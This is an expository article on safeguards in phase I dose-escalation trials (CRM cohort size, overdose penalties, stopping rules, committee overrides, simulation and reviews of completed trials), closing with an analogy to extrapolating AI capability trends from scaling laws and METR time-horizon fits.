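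In the second trial, a gap of hours or a day at the start would not have revealed the reaction, which took days of repeated dosing to appear. In Rennes in 2016, volunteers took BIA 10-2474, a drug that raises the level of the body's own cannabis-like compounds. One fell ill on the fifth day of daily doses, and the other five volunteers on the drug in his group took another dose the next morning. He died a week after entering hospital with neurological symptoms, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. A rule to suspend dosing for the whole group as soon as one member became seriously ill could have protected the other five.

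European regulators revised their guidance after the death, and the new version took effect on 1 February 2018, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* has a section on precautions to take between treating people in the same cohort, including sentinel dosing, in which one person receives the drug before the rest.

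Cancer trials can use the same precaution within a CRM cohort. Wheeler and colleagues note that regulators may require safety data from the first patient before the others in the cohort start. Suppose a trial treats 24 patients in cohorts of three and observes each patient for four weeks. If all three patients in a cohort start together, the observation periods take 32 weeks. Starting the second and third patients a week after the first raises the total to 40 weeks, compared with 96 weeks for treating all 24 patients one at a time. A one-week delay reveals only fast reactions in the first patient. Waiting the full four weeks would reveal every DLT the protocol counts in that patient before the others start, but the trial would need 64 weeks.

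A gap after the first patient helps little if the protocol does not state what happens when that patient has a DLT. A team that strictly follows the cohort rule would still give the next two patients the same dose. The team could instead refit the model early and give them whatever lower dose it recommends, which recovers much of the benefit of treating patients one at a time.

### Choosing the size

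Wheeler and colleagues suggest cohorts of one to three patients, and never more than the trial's maximum number of patients divided by the number of dose levels. With 24 patients and six levels, the limit is four, so cohorts of three are acceptable. With 12 levels, the limit is two. If a trial starts at the lowest dose and cannot skip levels, larger cohorts than this could use up all the patients before it reaches the highest dose.

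The number of patients who arrive during one observation period matters at least as much. In the leukaemia trial, nearly six arrived per period (1.15 a week for five weeks), so treating them one at a time would have meant turning many away. If a hospital sees one eligible patient every two months and outcomes take four weeks, cohorts save almost no time, because each patient's result is usually known before the next arrives.

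The choice of cohort size also depends on how toxic the first doses are expected to be. The rViscumin team treated patients one at a time because it expected few DLTs. Cohorts of three would have put 30 people instead of ten through the first ten levels, and if the drug was as mild there as it seemed, there would have been no DLTs to learn from. Near the MTD, a mistake does more harm and additional results are more useful, so a protocol can start with one patient per level and switch to cohorts of three once toxicity appears, as the accelerated designs of Simon and colleagues do.

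## Stopping rules, overdose penalties and the right to override the model

A low first dose, small dose increases and larger cohorts slow a trial's approach to a toxic dose. The trial can still continue when even the lowest dose is too toxic, because the basic CRM has no stopping rule. It can also return to a dose that has already harmed several patients. To reduce these risks, a team can penalise overdoses in the formula that picks the dose, set a rule for ending the trial, or let a committee overrule the model.

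### A replay of the everolimus trial

Mozgunov and Jaki used data from a real breast cancer trial to show how an overdose penalty changes the doses. Patients received everolimus with two other drugs, in one of three regimens: 5 mg a day, 10 mg a day or 30 mg once a week. Mozgunov and Jaki ranked the regimens as levels 1 to 3, from least to most toxic, and set a target DLT rate of 30%. In the trial, three of six patients had a DLT at level 1, six of 17 at level 2 and seven of ten at level 3.

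Mozgunov and Jaki drew outcomes from these totals and ran two versions of the CRM on those outcomes. Both versions started at dose level 1, treated patients in groups of three and could not skip a level. They differed only in the formula for choosing the next dose.

| Cohort | Ordinary CRM | CRM with overdose penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1: 0 of 3 with a DLT | Level 1: 0 of 3 with a DLT |
| 2 | Level 2: 1 of 3 | Level 2: 1 of 3 |
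| 3 | Level 2: 0 of 3 | Level 1: 3 of 3, trial stopped |
| 4 | Level 3: 3 of 3 | – |
| 5 and 6 | Level 2: 3 of 6 | – |
| 7 | Level 1: 3 of 3, trial stopped | – |

Ten of the 21 patients treated under the ordinary CRM had DLTs, compared with four of the nine treated under the penalised version. After the first cohort, both formulas favoured level 3, but the no-skipping rule held the second cohort at level 2. The rule could not keep the ordinary CRM from assigning level 3 two cohorts later.

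Mozgunov and Jaki ended both runs by assuming that a clinician would intervene after three DLTs in a row at the lowest level, rather than by applying a formula. Without that intervention, the ordinary CRM would have assigned level 1 again to an eighth cohort, at an estimated risk of about 42%.

The example overstates the benefit of the penalty because Mozgunov and Jaki chose a first cohort with no DLTs. The real trial had three DLTs among six patients at level 1, so this choice meant that the other three patients at that level all had DLTs, and whichever design returned there first would stop first. When they tried one, two or three DLTs in the first cohort instead, the two designs gave identical doses and never left level 1.

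It is also unclear whether the trial should have stopped. In the longer run, four of 12 patients (33%) at level 2 had a DLT, which is close to both the target and the real trial's rate of 35% at that level. The shorter run ended after three patients at level 2, too few to show this.

### How the penalty works

The ordinary rule picks the dose with the smallest squared distance between the estimated risk p and the target θ. The modified criterion divides that distance by a second term:

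δ = (p − θ)² / [p^a × (1 − p)^(2 − a)]

The number a lies between 0 and 2 and sets the balance between caution and accuracy. It is not the parameter of the dose-toxicity curve. The denominator shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so extreme risks receive very large penalties. A smaller a makes the penalty steeper on the toxic side.

Suppose that two of ten patients had a DLT at one dose and four of ten at the next, with a target of 30%. The estimates, 20% and 40%, are equally far from the target, so the ordinary rule rates the two doses equally. If a is 1, the penalties are 0.063 for the lower dose and 0.042 for the higher one, and the next patient gets the higher dose. This happens because the formula treats the 40% estimate as more uncertain and penalizes its distance from the target less. If a is 0.5, the penalties are 0.031 and 0.034, and the next patient gets the lower dose.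 Allowing for uncertainty therefore doesn't make the rule cautious unless a is also small enough.

The design averages the penalty over the whole posterior, so a dose gets a high penalty if the data leave a real chance that it is very toxic. With a set to 0.3, as in the everolimus replay, a true rate of 90% counts about 116 times as heavily as one of 50%, compared with nine times under squared distance. This is why one DLT among three patients at level 2 sent the trial back to level 1, although the decision was close, with an average penalty of 0.10 for level 1 and 0.12 for level 2.

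In simulations with 30 patients, six dose levels and a target of 25%, setting a to 0.3 cut the average number of DLTs per trial from 7.0 to 6.2 without making the choice of dose less accurate on average. A second set of simulations used 40 patients and a target of 33%. Lowering a from 0.65, which behaves almost like the ordinary CRM, to 0.10 prevented about two DLTs per trial, but the share of trials that chose the correct dose fell from 72% to 68%. Most of this loss came when the true MTD was one of the higher doses, because a cautious design gathers too little data at those doses.

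### Two other answers to overdosing

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) penalises overdoses by limiting the estimated probability that a dose exceeds the MTD, often to 25%. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) explain in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* that a 25% limit amounts to counting an overdose as three times as bad as an underdose of the same size. In a trial of the drug R115777, the team gradually raised the limit from 30% to 50%, where overdoses and underdoses count equally. Tighiouart and Rogatko cite simulations in which EWOC gave fewer patients doses above the MTD than the CRM did, but converged on the MTD more slowly when the limit stayed fixed. In Mozgunov and Jaki's comparison, the fixed-limit version caused about as many DLTs as their own most cautious setting, but found the correct dose 16 percentage points less often.

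In response to the same complaint about overdosing, *The continual reassessment method and its applications* (Ishizuka and Ohashi, 2001) kept the CRM but proposed monitoring the full posterior distribution of the DLT risk at each dose, where the original method used a single estimate. In the paper's simulations, this put fewer patients above the MTD without increasing the average squared error of the estimated risk. In the homoharringtonine trial, such monitoring would have shown how uncertain the recommendation of 6 mg was.

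Teams can combine a check of this kind with the earlier safeguards. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a trial of two drugs, M1774 and niraparib. Under its protocol, the team could escalate only to regimens that were sufficiently unlikely to have a DLT rate above 35%. The team also could not more than double the dose of M1774, or raise the dose of either drug after a DLT in the current cohort.

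### When to stop for toxicity

Penalties change which dose comes next, but there is always a next dose. Ending the trial takes a separate rule, which usually looks at the lowest level:

stop if P(R(d₁) > θ | data) ≥ 0.90

Here R(d₁) is the true DLT rate at the lowest dose. Wheeler and colleagues recommend a rule of this form and give 90% as an example of a high enough probability. They also list rules that stop a trial when more patients would add little information, for instance when the next few would almost certainly receive the same dose. Those rules shorten trials and reduce the number of patients needed, but they do not protect patients from a drug that is too toxic at every dose.

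The threshold has to be high because results from small cohorts are often misleading. Suppose a team stops whenever at least two of the first three patients at the lowest dose have DLTs. If the true rate there is 20%, exactly on target, the team will abandon a usable drug in 10% of trials. If the true rate is 50%, the same rule will fail to stop half of trials.

A 90% rule can also stop a trial later than a doctor would. Under the model and prior that Mozgunov and Jaki describe, the probability that level 1 exceeded the target was only about 75% when the shorter everolimus run ended, so the rule would have let that run continue after three DLTs in a row. It would not have stopped the longer run after 21 patients either.

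### Mapping the decisions of the Viola trial

The team behind the Viola trial wanted a stopping rule that would match its doctors' judgement. The patients had leukaemia that had returned after a stem-cell transplant. They all received azacitidine, and the aim was to find the right dose of lenalidomide to add. The seven dose levels were azacitidine alone and azacitidine with 2.5, 5, 10, 15, 25 or 50 mg of lenalidomide. The target toxicity rate was 20%, and the first cohort received 5 mg of lenalidomide.

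*Dose Transition Pathways* (Yap, Billingham and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team worked out the design's decisions in advance. A dose transition pathway is one possible sequence of results, with the doses the design would assign along the way. A table of pathways lets doctors see every decision before the first patient enters, without following the statistics. In Viola, if nobody in the first cohort had a DLT, the second would receive 10 mg. One DLT would lower the dose to 2.5 mg, and after two or three, the second cohort would receive azacitidine alone.

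A cohort of three can have zero, one, two or three DLTs, so three cohorts give 4³ = 64 pathways. Ten cohorts would give more than a million, which is why Yap and colleagues suggest mapping about three cohorts at a time. Mapping is also most useful for the early cohorts, because that is when the model has the least data and the doctors' judgement counts for more.

The Viola doctors accepted all the increases and decreases in the first table and disagreed with the model only about when to stop. They did not want to abandon the trial before testing azacitidine alone, however badly the first cohort went. Once three patients had received azacitidine alone, the doctors wanted to stop only if at least two of the three had DLTs. The statisticians coloured the pathways by the risk that the lowest level was too toxic, and adjusted the threshold until the model stopped where the doctors would. The final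 rule was to stop if there was more than a 72% chance that the DLT rate at the lowest level was above 30%, which was 10 percentage points over the target.

Readers can use the published model to check how much leeway the team had. The skeleton value was 0.03 at the lowest dose level and 0.12 at the starting level, and the logarithm of the curve's parameter had a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.75. Numerical integration gives these probabilities for the lowest level.

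| Results so far | Chance its DLT rate is above 20% | Chance its DLT rate is above 30% | Decision in Viola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 with a DLT at 5 mg | 86% | 70% | Go to the lowest level |
| 3 of 3 at 5 mg, then 1 of 3 at the lowest level | 88% | 69% | Stay at the lowest level |
| 2 of 3 at 5 mg, then 2 of 3 at the lowest level | 91% | 74% | Stop |

The threshold had to be above 70% to give the lowest level a chance and below 74% to stop when the doctors wanted to. A threshold of 75%, only three points above Viola's 72%, would have kept the trial going after four DLTs in six patients. The table also shows that Viola's rule was no laxer than the usual one, although 72% is well below 90%. The two percentages refer to different toxicity rates, and both rules lead to the same decision in these three cases.

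After changing the threshold, the team repeated its simulations to check that the design still performed well on average. The rule alerted the trial's steering committee rather than ending the trial automatically, and the committee would consider any outside evidence before deciding whether to stop.

The trial did not go to plan. *Combination Lenalidomide and Azacitidine* (Craddock, Slade and colleagues, 2019) reports that one patient received 25 mg by mistake instead of 15 mg, and that only 21 of the 29 patients treated counted towards the choice of dose. The statisticians recalculated the pathways to fit the actual cohorts. *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* found that only 10 of 45 trials had kept to their planned cohort size, so a table made before a trial will often need updating.

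The team named 25 mg as the MTD, two levels above its original guess. Thirteen of the 21 patients had received that dose, and two of them had DLTs. These were the only DLTs in the dose-finding data, so the trial never tested the carefully tuned stopping rule.

### What the dose committee sees

In many trials, the model's output is only a recommendation, and a committee of doctors and researchers makes the decision. Wheeler and colleagues advise giving the committee a short report after each cohort, with the recommended dose and the estimated DLT risk at every dose level, along with its uncertainty. The report should also list all side effects by type and severity, whether or not they counted as DLTs, and show any deaths separately.

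That list contains information the model never receives. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TiTE-CRM)* gives the example of severe difficulty swallowing during combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy for lung cancer, which is so common that doctors usually do not count it as a DLT. But if every patient at one dose developed it, the committee might reasonably judge that dose too high, while the model would have recorded no toxicity. New evidence from outside the trial can also justify a different dose.

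The committee can decide more than the next dose. In a trial of the antiviral drug molnupiravir, described in *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design*, the safety committee met after the last patient in each cohort had been followed for seven days. It could raise, lower or repeat the dose, stop the trial, or recommend a dose for phase II.

### Overrides in both directions

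The override in the homoharringtonine trial protected patients from a twelvefold increase, but a committee with the power to lower a dose can usually raise it too. A trial of quercetin, a plant compound, shows how that discretion can go wrong. The trial used a 3+3 design, whose simple rules make departures easy to see, and *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* lists several. The investigators raised the dose from 945 to 1,400 mg per square metre after a cohort with a DLT. Two later cohorts at 1,400 mg also had DLTs, yet the next cohort received the same dose. It had no DLTs, and the investigators then lowered the dose. Near the end of the trial, they again raised the dose directly after a DLT, from 630 to 945 mg.

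There may have been good clinical reasons for each decision. But once a team departs from its design this often, the simulations done beforehand no longer describe the actual trial. Yap and colleagues warn that repeated overrides also undermine confidence in the model. They think the pathways can help avoid this, because doctors can object to a decision while there is still time to change the design.

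A protocol could instead allow the committee to go below the recommended dose but never above it. This would keep the protection that the homoharringtonine patients had. But if one DLT lowered the model's recommendation too far, the committee could not correct it, and some patients would receive too little of the drug. The dose could also still rise if the committee changed the data. In the rViscumin trial, the committee reclassified an earlier DLT, and the refitted model then supported the higher dose. To prevent this, the protocol would also have to specify who may change a recorded outcome, and on what grounds.

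## Testing the modified design and checking it against completed trials

The safeguards in a CRM trial affect one another, so a team cannot judge each one separately. Statisticians therefore simulate the whole design before the first patient enters. They assume a true DLT rate for every dose level. For each simulated patient, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records a DLT if the number is below the true rate at the assigned dose. It then applies the design's rules to pick the next dose, as in a real trial. After thousands of simulated trials, the team can see how often the design finds the right dose and how many patients have DLTs.

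### Choosing what to simulate

Wheeler and colleagues advise simulating a scenario for each dose level in which that level is the MTD, plus one in which even the lowest dose is too toxic and one in which even the highest is too weak. They also suggest simulating unlikely extremes, such as several harmless levels followed by one far above the MTD. The dose that produces the target toxicity rate can also fall between two levels. The statisticians on Matchpoint, a trial with four dose levels and a target of 40%, included two such cases among their six scenarios.

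The case of a drug that is too weak at every level is common. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of the literature from 2020 to 2022, reports that 48% of dose-escalation trials never reached an MTD and only 2% placed the MTD below the lowest dose.

For each scenario, the team records how often the design selects each dose, how many patients receive each dose and how many have DLTs, along with the trial's size and length. Wheeler and colleagues recommend running the 3+3 design on the same scenarios and recording the random seed, the number that lets someone else reproduce the run. Simulating more trials reduces the margin of error. For a success rate near 50%, the margin is about three percentage points with 1,000 simulated trials and about one point with 10,000.

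The 3+3 design is easy to outperform, so statisticians also use a harder benchmark, a hypothetical trial in which they know exactly which doses each patient could tolerate. Its success rate shows roughly the best a design could do with the same number of patients. Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, criticize the CRM on other grounds but report that its one-parameter version came very close to this benchmark on average.

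*Challenges in implementing model-based phase I designs in a grant-funded clinical trials unit* describes how one unit simulated four stopping rules, three maximum sample sizes, three recruitment rates, two patterns for the timing of DLTs, and escalation with or without overdosing allowed. A full grid of these options has 144 combinations for every dose-toxicity scenario. The unit kept the ban on skipping dose levels during escalation in all its simulations.

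### Switching off one safeguard at a time

A team learns what a safeguard contributes by running the design with and without it on the same scenarios. The next table makes this comparison for the first step of a trial, using the six-level example from earlier sections (logistic curve, exponential prior, target of 20%, one patient at a time). It gives the second patient's risk of a DLT, calculated exactly from the formulas.

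| True DLT rates at levels 1 to 6 (%) | Start at level 3, no step limit | Start at level 3, step limit | Start at level 1, no step limit | Start at level 1, step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the skeleton: 5, 10, 20, 35, 50, 70 | 41% | 29% | 48% | 10% |
| Sudden rise: 2, 5, 10, 60, 80, 90 | 72% | 54% | 78% | 5% |
| All too toxic: 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 62% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| All too weak: 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 | 7% | 5% | 7% | 2% |

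A low start without a step limit gives the second patient the highest risk in all four scenarios. If the first patient has no DLT at level 1, the posterior mean of a rises from 1 to 1.44 and the estimated DLT risk at level 5 falls to 21%, so the second patient receives a dose four levels higher. A team that tested the low start only without a step limit would conclude that it was harmful, even though it gives the second patient the lowest risk when combined with the limit.

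If every dose is too toxic, neither safeguard helps much, because even the lowest level harms half of patients, and only a stopping rule can help. In the sudden-rise scenario, the 5% figure is less reassuring than it looks. The first three patients, at levels 1 to 3, have an 84% chance of avoiding any DLT. If they do, the fourth receives level 4, where the risk is 60%. The safeguards prevent a jump straight to level 5, but they cannot detect a sudden rise before someone has taken the dose.

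### How restricted versions compare with the 3+3

A calculation for one patient cannot show how a design behaves over a whole trial. Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Continual Reassessment Method to the Standard 3+3*, simulated complete trials with and without several of the safeguards. They used the curve and prior from the 1990 paper, set a target of 25%, and ran 1,000 trials for each of eight scenarios. In the versions that treated patients one at a time, each trial enrolled 20 patients.

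The table covers three of the scenarios, all with eight dose levels. Each cell shows the share of trials that found the MTD, the average share of patients treated at it, and the median number of DLTs. The first two versions started at the prior MTD, which was level 4, 6 and 4 in the three scenarios, respectively.

| Design | MTD at level 8 | MTD at level 4 | MTD at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM from the prior MTD, no step limit | 63% / 51% / 4 | 43% / 31% / 6 | 48% / 35% / 7 |
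| The same with a step limit | 61% / 46% / 4 | 43% / 31% / 6 | 48% / 36% / 6 |
| Step limit, starting at level 1 | 66% / 39% / 3 | 42% / 31% / 5 | 50% / 38% / 6 |
| Cohorts of three, starting at level 1 | 65% / 13% / 2 | 47% / 22% / 3 | 48% / 36% / 5 |
| 3+3 | 32% / 11% / 3 | 26% / 22% / 3 | 41% / 35% / 3 |

The step limit changed accuracy by at most two percentage points in any scenario, which is within the margin of error. Iasonos and colleagues conclude that trial teams can restrict dose jumps without losing efficiency. The limit slightly disadvantaged patients when the MTD was the top level, because fewer of them received it (46% instead of 51%).

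These results show little benefit from the limit, but it had few opportunities to prevent harm in the scenarios tested. In five of the eight, the top level was the MTD, so no patient could receive an overdose. When the MTD was level 2, the unrestricted design would move the second patient from level 4 to level 7 after one result without a DLT. But the true DLT rates at those levels were 50% and 63%, so the jump added little danger, and the limit lowers the second patient's overall risk of a DLT only from 42.5% to 38.5%. None of the eight scenarios had a sudden rise in the DLT rate between levels. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the limit has few drawbacks, but weak evidence about how much harm it can prevent.

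The CRM versions were clearly more accurate than the 3+3 design. In seven of the eight scenarios, they found the MTD in 41% to 69% of 20-patient or cohort-based trials, while the 3+3 found it in 23% to 41%. All the designs did badly in the eighth, where the top two doses had true toxicity rates of 24% and 28%, but confusing those doses would hardly matter to patients.

Trials using the 3+3 design had fewer DLTs when the MTD was one of the lower dose levels, but they were also smaller, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. With the MTD at level 2, a typical 3+3 trial had three DLTs among 12 patients, compared with six among 20 for the CRM with a step limit. With the MTD at level 4, the 3+3 had three among 18 and the CRM six among 20, a much wider gap in DLT rates. Starting at level 1 reduced the six to five, and treating patients in cohorts of three resulted in three DLTs among 21 patients.

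Whether the CRM needs fewer patients than the 3+3 depends on the number of dose levels and where the MTD falls among them. With five levels, the one-at-a-time versions of the CRM reached the MTD after a median of 14 to 17 patients, compared with 16 for the 3+3. With eight levels and the MTD at or near the top, the CRM took 15 to 18 patients and the 3+3 took 25. When the MTD was level 2, the 3+3 took only ten patients, compared with 17 for the CRM.

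A team can settle on a dose without knowing its toxicity well. In a second set of runs, Iasonos and colleagues let CRM trials continue until the 90% interval for the DLT rate at the MTD lay between 10% and 35%. At most 34% of the trials with five dose levels met this criterion before reaching the 30-patient limit.

The CRM's advantage in accuracy can also disappear when a trial has very few dose levels, because a misplaced prior can then cancel the benefit of the model. In *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley (2019) simulated trials with three levels and up to 18 patients. Across six scenarios, the 3+3 found the MTD in 46% of trials on average, and the CRM in 36% to 49%, depending on the prior and the cohort size. The 3+3 was right 30% of the time in its worst scenario, whereas one version of the CRM fell to 10%.

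### When the order of patients changes the result

Individual trials varied widely around all these averages. In one of the five-level scenarios of Iasonos and colleagues, the CRM with a step limit treated an average of 55% of patients at the MTD, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. In a trial of 20 patients, that is an average of 11 patients, with a standard deviation of about six.

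Oron and Hoff objected mainly to this variation. They compared the CRM and similar designs with older "up-and-down" designs, which use only the most recent outcomes. Both kinds of design found the MTD about equally often, but the number of cohorts treated at the true MTD varied much more from run to run under the CRM and similar designs. Oron and Hoff then changed the order in which the same simulated patients entered, and the results suggested that the order caused much of the variation.

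A small calculation shows how the order in which patients enter can change the next dose. It uses the 1990 skeleton, curve and prior, a target of 20% and a start at level 3. Two of the first three patients can tolerate level 4, and the other has a DLT at level 3 or above. If the sensitive patient enters last, the three receive levels 3, 4 and 4, and the fourth patient receives level 3. If the sensitive patient enters first, the three receive levels 3, 1 and 1, and the fourth receives level 2. The next results will then come from different parts of the curve. More data should correct the difference, but a phase I trial often ends after 20 or 30 patients.

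For the same reason, Oron and Hoff warn that a trial which settles on one dose has not necessarily found the MTD. They describe a trial by Pisters and colleagues with a target of 30%, in which the last 23 patients all received level 3. Seven of them had DLTs, which is almost exactly the target rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 53%. Oron and Hoff acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of the order effect, only simulations and an explanation of how it could arise.

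### The case for going up and down

Oron and Flournoy (2024), in *Up-and-Down*, argued that statisticians had neglected these simpler designs, which researchers developed in the 1940s for sensory studies and tests of explosives. An up-and-down design involves no estimation during the trial. A fixed rule moves the dose by at most one level at a time and determines the DLT rate around which the doses gather. Oron and Flournoy find this balance point by setting the probability of going up equal to the probability of going down.

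Suppose the dose rises one level after three patients without a DLT and falls one level if any of the three has one. If the true rate is p, the balance condition is

(1 − p)³ = 1 − (1 − p)³, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/3) = 0.206

This rule therefore suits a target of about 20%. It doesn't require a skeleton, so the team avoids the risk of choosing a bad one. Oron and Flournoy report that such designs find the right dose as well as the newer designs do and are generally far more robust.

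The drawback is that the dose never settles. If the six-level skeleton is exactly right, this rule in the long run treats 31% of patients below the MTD, 35% at it and 34% above it. A CRM that has settled correctly would give almost every patient the MTD, as O'Quigley and Conaway argue is ethically required. But a CRM can also settle on the wrong level and give most of its later patients the wrong dose. Its errors are therefore concentrated in some trials, while those of up-and-down designs are spread over all of them. Neither simulated averages nor the ethical argument for using the best estimate can establish which is preferable for a patient who does not know which kind of trial theirs will be.

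### What 53 completed trials can show

*Adaptive dose-finding studies* (Iasonos and O'Quigley, 2014) reviewed 53 cancer trials published between January 2003 and September 2013 that used the CRM, a version with overdose control, or a version for side effects that appear late. On average, DLTs occurred in 18% of all patients and 36% of those treated at levels above the MTD. The trials treated 39% of patients at the MTD and 74% either there or one level away.

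Iasonos and O'Quigley conclude that the review confirms the safety of these designs. The 18% DLT rate is low, below the usual targets. But "one level away" includes both higher and lower doses, so we can't tell from the 74% how many patients received too much. The other averages allow a rough estimate. If 36% of the patients above the MTD had DLTs and 18% of all patients did, at most half of all patients were treated above it. If the rate at the MTD was 20%, the maximum falls to 28%. This treats the 53 trials as one large trial, which is not strictly valid because the averages come from trials of different sizes.

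A more basic limit is that the review takes the MTD to be the dose each trial selected. If a trial selected the wrong dose, the patients who received it still count as treated at the MTD. The results therefore do not refute Oron and Hoff's objection.

Designers also can't infer from the low DLT rate which safeguard was responsible. The 53 trials were not randomly assigned to their designs, and they differed in their drugs, patients and definitions of a DLT. There are also few unrestricted trials for comparison. Iasonos and colleagues noted in 2008 that most clinicians were uncomfortable with skipping dose levels and that the restricted version was more likely to be used in practice. The teams were also a small and probably unusual group. Surveys cited by Wheeler and colleagues found model-based designs in only 1.6% of phase I trials from 1991 to 2006 and 5.4% from 2008 to 2014.

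*The performance of model-based versus rule-based phase I clinical trials*, a wider review that did include trials with fixed rules, compared results from 172 completed trials. The share of patients with DLTs was almost the same, at 13% in model-based trials and 14% in rule-based trials. Model-based trials took 26 months instead of 36 and treated 31% of patients below the recommended dose instead of 40%. Both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25 and p = 0.73), and this comparison was not randomised either.

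### Two trials that dropped the step limit

Individual trials are more informative about what happens without a particular safeguard. Oron and Hoff describe a trial by Mathew and colleagues, published in 2004, that had six dose levels, a target of 30% and cohorts of six, and did not limit the size of dose increases.

| Cohort | Level | Patients with a DLT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 of 4 |
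| 3 | 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 of 6 |

After the first cohort, the dose jumped three levels, and the doctors cut the second cohort short. Half of the 22 patients had dose-limiting toxicities. With a step limit, the second cohort would have received level 4, and four people would have been spared the highest dose. Most of the harm would still have occurred, because level 4 was also very toxic and the large cohorts exposed six patients to it at once.

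The team then named level 3 as the MTD. When Oron and Hoff refitted the model, it gave level 2 both as the dose for the last cohort and as the MTD. The team had apparently overruled the model in favour of a higher dose, and the trial's consulting statistician could not recall why.

Neuenschwander and colleagues began with a step limit and later waived it. Their trial had 15 levels and started at the lowest, while the prior put the MTD at level 10. The first 16 patients, at levels 1 to 4, had no DLTs, and the model's estimate of the MTD rose to level 12. The researchers agreed to skip from level 4 to level 7. Both patients at level 7 had DLTs, but the model's recommended dose was still higher, at level 9. The team stopped the trial to redesign it with a two-parameter curve and a decision rule that penalised toxicity more heavily.

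The limit had kept the dose well below the model's recommendation without correcting the model, so when the researchers relaxed it, patients were exposed to the full error. A simulation in which the first 16 patients had no DLTs and the next two had them would have revealed the problem beforehand. The team could also have found it without a simulation by mapping the first few cohorts, as the Viola team did.

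### Which safeguards are now routine

*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* reports that 96% of trials from 2020 to 2022 started at the lowest dose. Of these trials, 74% used the 3+3 design, down from 88% in an earlier review, so the 96% figure describes phase I practice in general rather than the CRM alone.

The step limit has almost the same standing. Oron and Flournoy disagree with the CRM's supporters about much else, but they call the limit a widely, though not universally, accepted guideline across dose-finding designs, and their own designs include it. Researchers agree less about how strongly to penalise overdoses. Wheeler and colleagues suggest replacing the usual decision rule with one that picks the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target without exceeding it. This protects more patients from overdoses but may take longer to reach the MTD.

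Wheeler and colleagues also ask teams to write a report on their simulations, including the designs they compared and the scenarios they used, and to attach it to the protocol or the statistical analysis plan. The research ethics committee should be able to read the report, and some regulators require it. Outsiders then have a chance to notice a missing scenario, such as the sudden rise that the 2008 comparison left out.

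Some figures support the complaint that caution is too slow. In the review of 172 trials, between a third and two fifths of patients received less than the dose eventually recommended. The high proportion of recent trials that never reached an MTD is ambiguous evidence because it has at least two possible causes. Some teams may have escalated too slowly and run out of patients or money, but others may have tested drugs that were tolerable at every dose on the list, in which case faster escalation would not have helped.

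## How far forecasts of AI progress can be trusted from one step to the next

A company that trains AI systems faces a version of the same problem. Its next model will go beyond anything it has tested, so it has to judge that model from a curve fitted to earlier ones. This judgement combines three forecasts. The first uses the amount of computation to predict the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The second extends a trend to predict what the model will be able to do. The third predicts how much harm those capabilities will cause. This third forecast corresponds to the dose-toxicity curve and has the least data behind it.

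### From computation to training loss

Developers commonly describe the loss with a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The constants A and α determine how fast the loss approaches E. A developer can estimate all three constants from small models and then predict the loss of a large one. This is still extrapolation, but every training run produces a loss on the same scale, so the developer soon learns whether the forecast was right.

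The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models improved over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. If perplexity falls from 8 to 7, the loss falls from 2.08 to 1.95. Neither measure shows which tasks the model has learned to do. OpenAI's figures also cover only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, so they would not reflect any abilities added by later training.

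### From test results to a time horizon

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. In a March analysis, METR (2026) gives the curve behind this number:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The 9-AC brain cancer trial used the same two-parameter curve. Task length, on a logarithmic scale, takes the place of the dose, and a failed task takes the place of a DLT.

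METR fits h and β separately for each model, using about 230 tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. As in the leukaemia trial, results at one end of the curve can change the estimate at the other. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and moves its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

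METR gets the trend from a second fit. It plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and draws a straight line through them, which gives a constant doubling time. Forecasters extend this line to predict the horizons of models that don't exist yet.

### A projection from the January 2026 table

In January, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. It also published doubling times for three overlapping spans of the same series. If D is the doubling time in days, the projected horizon a year later is 320 × 2^(365/D) minutes.

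| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Projected horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 93 hours |

METR's confidence interval for the middle doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives projections of 26 to 57 hours. The other two doubling times lie outside that interval, so the choice of starting year makes more difference than the statistical error in that fit. We can't tell from the data which year is right. An earlier start includes periods that may have little to do with current methods, while a later one leaves only a few models to fit.

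The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The slowest trend from the bottom of that interval leads to 10 hours, and the fastest trend from the top leads to 211 hours. These extremes show how wide a range of outcomes the table allows, but they are not a proper confidence interval, because reaching either one would require large errors in the same direction in both the starting value and the trend.

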